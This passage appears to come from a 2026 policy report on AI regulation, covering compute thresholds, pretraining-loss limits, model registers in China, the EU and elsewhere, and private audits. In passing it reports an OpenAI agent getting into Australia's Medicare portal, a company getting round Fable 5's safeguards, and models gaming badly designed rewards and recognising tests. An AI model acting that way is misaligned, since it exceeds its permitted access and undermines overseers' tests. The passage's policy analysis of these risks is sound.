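Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold by dividing up the world's supply of AI compute. They assume that the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They also assume that companies use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They allocate between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute to the largest run, and the rest to smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

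Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead begins by projecting the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. It then estimates how many models developers will release and how far their training compute will fall below that of the largest. Kumar and Manning's ranges below are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch's run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario.

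| Forecast | Threshold | By | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. To reach their middle forecasts, the number above 10^25 would have to double about every 18 months and the number above 10^26 about every eight months. A reliable count for December 2026 would require figures that most developers keep secret. Still, Epoch's middle forecast of 30 models above 10^26 by January looks high. Epoch assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but the largest known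 run has not been surpassed since July 2025, and Anthropic added few models above 10^26 in 2026.

Kumar and Manning warn that their totals differ from a regulator's caseload. The EU won't regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and may not count image generators as general-purpose. On the other hand, companies that modify someone else's model could take on duties, and the forecast leaves them out. The totals are also cumulative, so they include models that nobody uses any more. The number of new models each year is a better guide to how many examinations a regulator must do.

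The forecast's own assumptions allow a rough estimate of that number. In Kumar and Manning's data, when one group of models is ten times the size of another, developers spend about ten times as much compute on it in total. The two groups therefore contain roughly the same number of models. Their middle forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. If each further factor of ten adds about 15 more, then

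new models per year above a threshold ≈ 15 × log10(largest run / threshold)

With the largest training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 new models a year would exceed 10^25 FLOP and about 10 would exceed 10^26. If the largest run then grew fivefold each year for two years, these counts would rise to about 46 and 31. An AI Office unit that stayed at 37 people would go from about one and a half examiners for each new model above 10^25 FLOP to fewer than one.

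Kumar and Manning's alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest run, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. The workload would then stay at around 15 models a year (90 per cent interval 6 to 35). This would be easier to staff, but developers' duties would depend on what their rivals did. At present the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. If the company kept its run secret, nobody else would know where the threshold was.

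### What happens when the threshold stays fixed

If the largest training run grows 5 times a year, it grows tenfold in

12 × ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 17 months

A fixed threshold that only the largest model reaches today will therefore be a tenth of the largest model's training compute in less than a year and a half, and many more developers will have models above it.

Algorithmic progress causes the opposite problem, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and used it to estimate this progress. They found that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year, which is faster than most earlier estimates. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 after

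12 × ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 15 months

The table extends both trends by three years. Its last column uses the slower, threefold rate of progress that Epoch assumed when it estimated the best length for a training run.

| Years from now | Largest run | Compute for an ability that now needs 10^26, at sixfold progress | The same, at threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
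| 2 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If the training compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, a developer could reproduce today's ability in three years for about $650,000, at $2 per hour for an H100. The estimate comes from test scores, so it may not hold for every dangerous skill, and outsiders can't use methods that the leading companies keep secret. But even a threefold yearly fall would bring the compute needed below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

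Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on which danger it is meant to address. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as the compute needed for that ability falls, by a factor of six a year if the estimate is right. If the worry is that the newest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training run. Heim and Koessler list other reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are safe, or better defences in society. They also mention that cheaper computing will bring in developers with fewer resources. A legislature that writes one number into law must use it for both purposes, and the number will probably suit each of them less well every year.

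Heim and Koessler discuss a measure called effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations in a training run by the efficiency of the developer's methods. It would track a model's ability better than a count of operations alone. But a regulator would have to know how efficient those methods are, and developers guard that information more closely than almost anything else.

### Reinforcement learning, use and imitation

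Even without progress in pretraining, two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually took about 1 per cent as much, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. That was sensible in 2024, but they also noted that improvements after pretraining could raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model just below the EU's threshold could then match one that used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

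The later stages of training made OpenAI's GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5, another of its 2025 models, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning for a smaller model because doing the same for a large one would have needed more experiments and training data than the company had time for. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

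The AI Act and SB 53 both count compute used for reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's recitals also mention compute used to generate synthetic data. This makes it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by moving work to a later stage. But total compute still predicts ability less well than it once did, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one spent on pretraining. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, whose pretraining used about a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025, R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics tests.

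A model's training compute does not include the compute spent when people use it. In AISI's tests, models completed much longer hacking tasks when they had a larger token budget, with no change in their training compute. A customer who pays for more tokens can therefore get abilities that the developer did not see in its own tests, and a regulator relying on a training-compute threshold would have no warning.

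Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also weakens the link. The new model benefits from the much larger training run behind those answers, but if the two developers are rivals, only the new model's own run counts towards its total. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation is only part of this advantage, because laboratories that trail by a few months can also copy proven methods. Either way, they can reach a given ability with less compute than the first developer used, so a threshold based on the first developer's compute will be too high for them.

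### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic says it proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2026, and Mowshowitz's *AI #173* recorded at the time that the company published two policy frameworks that month. By October, a bill Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to it on X on 17 October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for companies at the true frontier, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

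Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation. He argued that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to identify them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports another objection, that safety rules have fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small competitor. On that view, Anthropic would gain from rules it had helped to write.

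Sam McCandlish answered on 4 December with the disclosure about Claude's training compute. If it is right, some models that advanced the state of the art used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and Sacks was wrong about where the frontier is. The largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used only 50 times that threshold. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP may well exist, but a threshold that high would have excluded some of the most capable models publicly available this year.

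The disclosure also shows a weakness in California's law. SB 53 requires reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to be exempt. Anthropic can still be subject to the law because of its larger models, and it publishes much about the smaller ones. But a less forthcoming company could lawfully publish nothing about a similarly capable model.

Sacks has a stronger argument about the future. At $2 per hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in three years. A threshold based only on compute would then cover many companies that aren't working at the frontier. Anthropic intends its proposal for large developers, so its effect on startups depends on how the final bill defines "large".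 If the definition is narrow, a startup could train a model of 10^25 FLOP without any obligations to the government, but if it is broad, Sacks would be right within a few years.

Anthropic's interest is less straightforward than Sacks suggests. Rules can protect an established company from smaller rivals, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unlike one of 10^26, would also cover any Anthropic models trained with an amount of compute between the two.

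### Choosing developers by size

A law could replace the compute threshold with one based on a company's revenue or AI spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, does this for its strictest provisions. Its full licensing scheme applies only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill also covers public safety frameworks, incident reports and the risks of models that companies use in-house.

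A company's size is easier to verify than a model's training compute because auditors already check company accounts. Under a spending threshold, a company also can't escape its duties by switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning or by using number formats that change the compute count. Any sensible spending threshold would cover Anthropic, whatever the size of its individual models. Much of the danger from AI now comes from what a company does with its models before release, as the Medicare breach showed. Rules for whole companies cover this more naturally than rules for single models.

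Revenue alone would be a poor test, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a company that gives its models away may never earn much from them. A spending threshold would include both, but it would still miss a small developer that used distillation to build a dangerous model cheaply. Regulators would also have to define AI spending, or companies would move some of it to a partner's accounts.

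Company size therefore seems best for choosing which companies a regulator should watch continuously, and training compute for giving early notice of unusually large training runs by anyone else. California already uses both, but it considers a company's revenue only if the company has exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A law that covered companies exceeding either limit would miss fewer capable models, but regulators would have more companies to supervise.

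### Choosing models by test scores

If the law is meant to regulate what models can do, it could apply to any model that scores above a certain level on capability tests. This would avoid most of the problems with compute thresholds, because test scores reflect the effects of better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation. Kaplan prefers capability tests such as the Epoch index, taken after all training is complete, to a limit on any one stage of training.

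Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as an initial filter because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator would learn that a model needed examining only after the developer had finished it, and perhaps after staff had begun to use it. The developer would also usually run the tests, and would have a reason to stop trying to raise the score just before it reached the legal limit.

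Scores also vary with the choice of tests. Epoch gives OpenAI's o3 model a score of 147 on its index, with a 90 per cent interval from about 145 to 149, while o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the same index. A law that applied from 148 would therefore cover o3 under Anthropic's calculation but not under Epoch's. The difference is small compared with the 14 points by which the best score rises each year, but companies would have good reason to dispute it in court.

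The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models. Examiners would have to keep writing harder tests, and each change would alter what a given score meant in law. Despite these problems, regulators can use test scores as a second step, to decide which of the 25 or so new models a year above 10^25 FLOP to examine first and which models below that threshold to designate.

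### Choosing models by pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers can take before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers measure this loss, also called log-perplexity, on text that the model did not see in training. If the model gives the correct next token the probability p each time, then over N tokens

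loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40 per cent. A recent model with a loss of 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

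Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they would not pass until they had met a specific goal for understanding and monitoring AI. These would be industry commitments, but a law could also use loss to decide which models need examination. Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so algorithmic progress would not make a loss threshold outdated as it does a compute threshold.

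Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as IT之家 reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet their scores differ by more than 15 points. Pachocki had conceded that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, but these examples show that the omission can lead regulators to prioritize a less capable model over a more capable one.

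Kaplan adds that a limit might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. Developers could also manipulate the measure. For example, a developer near a limit on loss for computer code might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Anthropic's automated scores for bad behaviour have been lower for its larger models, at 2.67 for Fable 5.2 against 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. This is some evidence that stronger pretraining doesn't itself make models behave worse, but Kaplan treats it with caution because the larger models are also better at recognising tests.

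Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens in its own way. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses therefore have different scales, and only the shapes of their curves are comparable. This problem looks solvable. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring loss per byte of text in future, so that the choice of tokens no longer matters. A public institute such as AISI could hold the test text in secret, which would also make it harder for developers to train for the test.

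Loss could give regulators useful warning even if it is a bad limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

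If the recent rate is real and continues, the loss will fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has not proposed a value or date for the first limit. OpenAI could therefore reach the range where he expects new abilities before the companies have agreed on how to respond.

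## What would mandatory registration do, and what has it done where it exists?

A threshold helps a regulator only if the regulator learns which models are above it. Registration legally requires a company to give an authority specified facts about a model or system and to keep them current, but the company doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Supporters describe registration as a first step that even a small regulator can manage. China's register of algorithms, which has existed since 2022, is the best available test of that claim.

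Registration differs from public disclosure, which is much of what California's SB 53 requires. A company can publish a safety framework while the state still has no list of the models in use. An incident report covers a single event, and a licence is permission a company must have before releasing a product. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) calls registration a "check-the-box activity" that lets a government monitor a field and respond when something goes wrong, while licensing takes far more review. It adds that laws often blur the two. An official who can refuse to accept a registration has much the same power as a licensing official.

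A register won't reveal a fault that the developer has missed. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier tests, according to *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory testing before release. With a register, those officials could have looked up whom to call at Anthropic and which tests it had run, but they would still have needed someone to examine the model.

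### Two proposals for a register of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that countries register models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which was then four months old. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed misleading information could lose its registration.

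Hadfield and colleagues expect most honest companies to register their models, which would let the authorities look harder at anyone who doesn't. This could work for a popular chatbot, since anyone could notice that it was missing from the registry. It would be much less useful against a group that trains a model in private, because officials can't notice that a model is missing if they have never heard of it.

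The penalty is also strong, because if nobody may use an unregistered model, an official could take a model off the market by removing it from the register. The government would then have much of the power of a licensing authority, but would use it after release. The proposal doesn't explain how a developer could contest such a decision.

A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, worked out the details of a registry in *AI Model Registries*. They leave out licensing because they think tests of AI models and standards for securing them are still too immature for an authority to enforce with confidence. Developers would mostly hand over information they already have, and officials would learn about the technology by running the registry.

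### What an entry should describe

A register of models is short because one entry can cover thousands of products. A register of systems is much longer, but it can show an equality regulator which software employers use to choose staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. An entry for a company stays accurate when the company replaces its model, but it doesn't tell a hospital inspector which model reads the scans.

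Agents would be the hardest to register one by one. A company can start thousands of them in an hour and shut them down when they finish their tasks, so most entries would be out of date before anyone read them. An authority would do better to register the company that runs the agents and require it to keep logs.

McKernon and colleagues want each entry in the register to identify the developer and give an emergency contact. It would also cover the model's size, training compute, training data, general design and purpose, the hardware and security, and which parts of the model the public can download. Developers would report the results of any tests they had run and explain how they monitor the model after release, but registration wouldn't require them to run particular tests.

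Some of these fields allow a quick check. Suppose an entry gives a model 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer's figure is a ninth of the correct value. An official can find the error with simple arithmetic and ask the developer to explain it. This check would catch a mistake or a careless lie, but it would not catch a developer that falsified all three numbers consistently, unless the authority could compare them with records of chip use.

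McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before releasing it to the public, because the facts about it are fairly settled by then and developers wouldn't have to report every experiment. But the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal version, so this rule might not have covered it. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release and think governments should eventually see models during development, which would require more staff and more cooperation from companies.

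Under one proposal, a model would require registration if it exceeded limits on compute, training data or size, or if it was trained in a dangerous field such as biological weapons. The proposal's example of a compute limit is 10^26 FLOP, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

McKernon and colleagues would let the public check whether a given model was on the register, but only approved officials could read most of the register, because test results could help an attacker and details of training could help a rival. But outside researchers would be unable to spot errors in the restricted material, which matters most where the authority has few experts of its own.

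McKernon and colleagues suggest turnover-based fines for developers that don't register, but they put more weight on requiring business customers to use only registered models. A phone maker, for example, would demand proof of registration before building a model into its phones, so the authority would get some enforcement without hiring inspectors. They don't think prosecuting ordinary users is worthwhile.

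The table compares their design with four registers that already have a basis in law or government policy.

| Register | What an entry describes | Who can read it | What happens to those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | A model or family of models | Officials, though anyone can check that an entry exists | Fines and lost customers |
| China's filing of generative AI | A service open to the public | Officials, with basic facts published | The service can't launch |
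| EU notification of systemic risk | A general-purpose model | The Commission, which publishes a list of models | Fines, and the Commission can designate the model itself |
| EU database of high-risk systems | A system, or a public body's use of one | Mostly everyone | Fines |
| UK government register | An algorithm used by central government | Everyone | No penalty |

### How China's filing works

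China's register began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. At first, companies had to file within 10 working days after launching a service. Later rules on synthetic media and generative AI used the same register and required companies to assess their own security, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

China has since added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes it using official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers agreed on the main steps but contradicted one another on some points, such as who starts the process.

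A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its service is open to the public, it then prepares a second file with a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that officials at the provincial internet regulator, or their contractors, use to test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Once they are satisfied, the service gets a filing number.

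According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Chinese technical standard defines 31 risks for companies to test for, and developers run the tests themselves or have others run them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small compliance website, gives the minimum as 2,000 questions on the 31 risks, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It estimates that the whole procedure takes three to six months.

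Most of this testing concerns what a chatbot may say. China's rules require chatbots' answers to reflect "core socialist values", and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to concentrate on content. A filing number is therefore evidence that a model avoids forbidden topics, but very weak evidence that it can't help someone break into a power station. Other governments can still learn from how the register works, even if they don't share its purpose.

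### Does filing in China amount to approval?

Scholars disagree about how closely China's AI registration resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treat registration more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe.

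For public generative AI services, the evidence favours Sheehan. Officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline indefinitely. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also classifies the Chinese system as approval before market entry. No company formally fails, since it can always change its model and try again, but it can't lawfully launch without a registration number.

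Zhang's description fits products that use a model someone else has already filed. Their makers register with the local internet regulator, and Pi and colleagues say this simpler process is mainly for record-keeping, without a full review beforehand. China therefore licenses the underlying services and has something closer to true registration for the applications built on them.

The Chinese government publishes only successful filings, so the number rejected or abandoned is unknown. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing process. Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer a public service. The share of models that had not completed the process therefore does not show how many officials rejected.

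### The growth of the Chinese register

The latest figures come from a notice the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Figures for earlier years come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Each doubling time covers the period since the row above.

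| Date | Services filed | Doubling time | Applications registered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | | 105 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 9 months | 435 | 6 months |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 14 months | 955 | 9 months |

The doubling times have lengthened, but the regulators' workload has kept growing. They accepted about 37 service filings a month in 2025 and 67 a month in September and October 2026. Over the same period, registrations of applications rose from about 28 a month to 112. Together the two lists have 2,200 entries, though some of the products may no longer exist.

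One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the national regulator was struggling with the volume and was considering a full review for high-risk models only. Later figures are consistent with the regulator having eased its reviews in some such way. Applications made up about a quarter of all entries at the end of 2024, but 63 per cent of those added in September and October 2026, so most new entries now go through the lighter process. Their share could also have risen simply because more companies are building on existing models.

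China has also given companies reasons to register besides fear of punishment. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. The payment probably brings in companies that would not otherwise have registered, but it also rewards companies for splitting one product into several entries.

Applications must give the name and number of the filed model they use, in a prominent place or on their product page. This lets users see which model is behind an app, and helps officials who find a fault in a model trace the products that depend on it. Few other governments could trace those products today.

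### The EU's two registers

The AI Act creates one register for models and another for systems. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its training ends, which is earlier than under McKernon and colleagues' proposal and early enough to arrange tests.

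The notification must show that the model meets the threshold, and a provider must use the same notification to make any case for an exemption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

This duty relies on providers to count their training compute honestly. Outside estimates are too rough to show that a provider slightly above the threshold should have reported, so the Office would have to demand the company's records.

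The second register is a public database of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Articles 49 and 71 of the Act require providers to enter their contact details, the system's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, and the countries where they sell it. Public authorities must register the systems they use. Only certain authorities can read entries about policing, migration and border control. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory, because the Act puts its safety requirements elsewhere.

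The Act also requires providers to register a system that falls into a high-risk category but that they consider exempt because it poses little risk. These entries are among the more useful ones, because companies have an interest in deciding that their systems are exempt, and without the entries a national authority would have to find out which companies had done so. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of the AI Omnibus, but the Council's negotiating position restored it.

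The postponement of the high-risk rules matters more in the short run, because providers have little reason to fill in the database before December 2027. National authorities will therefore spend another year without the list that was meant to show them what they supervise. Many of them are still deciding whom to hire and could use the list to plan.

### New York, Ireland and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, will require the largest developers of advanced models to register from 1 January 2027 by filing a statement that identifies the company and its owners. They will file it with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will know whom to contact after an incident, but it will have to learn about individual models from the reports that developers publish.

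Ireland plans its own national AI register. A bill the government published in June 2026 would put a new AI Office of Ireland in charge of the register, according to Mondaq (2026). An earlier draft would have made this office a market surveillance authority, a body that can investigate AI systems. The published bill leaves those powers with existing sector regulators, which can enter premises, demand records and in some cases read source code.

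This division could work if the sector regulators use the register to choose whom to inspect. It could also produce a register that no regulator takes responsibility for. An AI Office official who notices an implausible entry will have to persuade another body, with its own priorities, to investigate it. Guha and colleagues warn of this problem in the United States, where no agency has authority over all uses of AI and splitting a register among several would make wider trends hard to see.

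Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a summary of each algorithmic tool they use and a fuller account of how it works, including its risks. According to Pi and colleagues, no regulator checks the entries, and departments face no penalty for leaving something out. This requires very little of the state, but the public has to do the checking, and it can't check a tool that no department has listed. Guha and colleagues cite a similar omission in the United States, where Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial recognition system out of its published AI inventory.

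### Is registration cheap enough for a weak regulator?

The staff time a registry needs depends on how many entries there are and how closely officials read them. For a rough comparison, suppose an official works 220 days a year and needs one day to check an entry for obvious errors or ten days to review it properly. Both of these times per entry are guesses.

| Task | Entries | Days per entry | Full-time staff |
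|---|---|---|---|
| Check new models above the EU's threshold | 25 a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Review the same models | 25 a year | 10 | 1 |
| Check applications at China's recent rate | 224 in two months | 1 | 6 |
| Review services at China's recent rate | 133 in two months | 10 | 36 |
| Check a database of 10,000 systems | 10,000 a year | 1 | 45 |

Even the AI Office, with its small safety unit, could keep a short list of the most capable models without much difficulty. A register that covers every hiring tool in Europe could need dozens of people just to catch obvious errors. Weak regulators therefore have a strong case for a narrow register but a poor one for a broad register, unless they accept leaving most entries unread.

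Guha and colleagues think that supporters of mandatory registration underestimate the work it requires. Someone has to verify what companies submit, and some claims about an AI model may be impossible to check without a full audit. Their main example is the US register of clinical trials. Sponsors must report results to a federal database on time or risk fines of thousands of dollars a day. One study found that almost 55 per cent of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

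Clinical trial registration is a good example because the conditions were favourable. Trials are easier to define than AI models, the authorities know most of their sponsors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is far larger than any AI regulator. If the FDA couldn't get half of these sponsors to report properly, a new office with a handful of staff shouldn't expect prompt and complete entries just because the law requires them.

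Guha and colleagues also expect companies to design their systems to avoid the rules. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit. A developer could similarly stay just under a limit on compute or test scores. Officials would then have to work out whether the developer's system still posed the danger the rules were meant to address.

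These are good reasons to keep a register small and fund some checking, but they don't show that regulators would be better off without one. Guha and colleagues themselves explain what a register makes possible. Suppose three hospitals report mistakes by three differently named products. If a register shows that all three use the same model, the regulator can open one investigation and warn every other hospital that uses it. Without the register, each report may look like an isolated fault.

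Registration can also change what companies do before any inspection. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, and suggest that AI developers could record in advance which tests they plan to run on a model, as medical researchers do for trials, so that they can't quietly drop the tests that go badly. Cuéllar co-wrote both this critique and the 2023 proposal, and the two are compatible. Registration helps most when officials need the information for a specific decision, such as which model to test next.

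### Open-weight models and frequent updates

Both kinds of register depend on somebody remaining responsible for a model. That becomes less certain once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model, train it further and pass it on. Removing the original from the register would not affect the copies. McKernon and colleagues therefore want the register to record which parts of a model are open, and they expect that open models may have to meet stricter safety requirements before release, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

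The number of copies is also a problem. Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote. Registering even 1 per cent of them would have meant 1,200 entries, about as many services as China has filed in total. Most would have come from students, researchers and small companies. Guha and colleagues warn that burdening these people could leave governments knowing less, because much of what is known about large models comes from research on open ones.

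A sensible rule would leave the duty to register with the original developer and extend it to someone who modifies the model only if the change is large. Deciding what counts as large is difficult. A rule based on compute would miss some of the most important changes, such as a small amount of fine-tuning that undoes safety training.

The same difficulty arises when a developer updates its own model. GPT-3 began as a group of eight models and grew to at least 50. McKernon and colleagues propose letting a developer register such a family once and describe only its most capable members in full. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or a specific dangerous ability. Developers would confirm or correct all their entries twice a year.

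If OpenAI had filed GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as one family, it might not have had to describe GPT-5 in full, because GPT-5 took less compute even though it was more capable. Only the test of dangerous abilities would reliably catch an improvement of this kind, and McKernon and colleagues concede that good tests of those abilities did not yet exist. Six months is also a long time between updates when new versions appear so often.

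China sets a much shorter deadline. Companies must update their entries within 10 to 20 working days, according to Pi and colleagues. Yet in September and October 2026, when about 1,100 services were on the list, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change to just one entry. Developers surely altered far more than one of these models in two months. Either most alterations don't count as changes to the filed information, or companies aren't reporting them. Officials may hear of some alterations through their regular contact with the larger companies, but the published list shows only which services China once accepted and very little about the models they run today.

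## Can outside auditors, fees or AI tools make up for small staffs?

An authority can use a register to find out whom to contact, but somebody still has to examine the models and read the companies' reports. An authority that can't hire enough people for this can leave part of the work to private auditors, share experts with other regulators, charge companies for their supervision, or use AI to help its staff do more. Each option still leaves some expert work that only the authority can do.

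### Private audits at four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check the developers of the most capable models, using deep access to non-public information. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with laws, industry standards and its own policies. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

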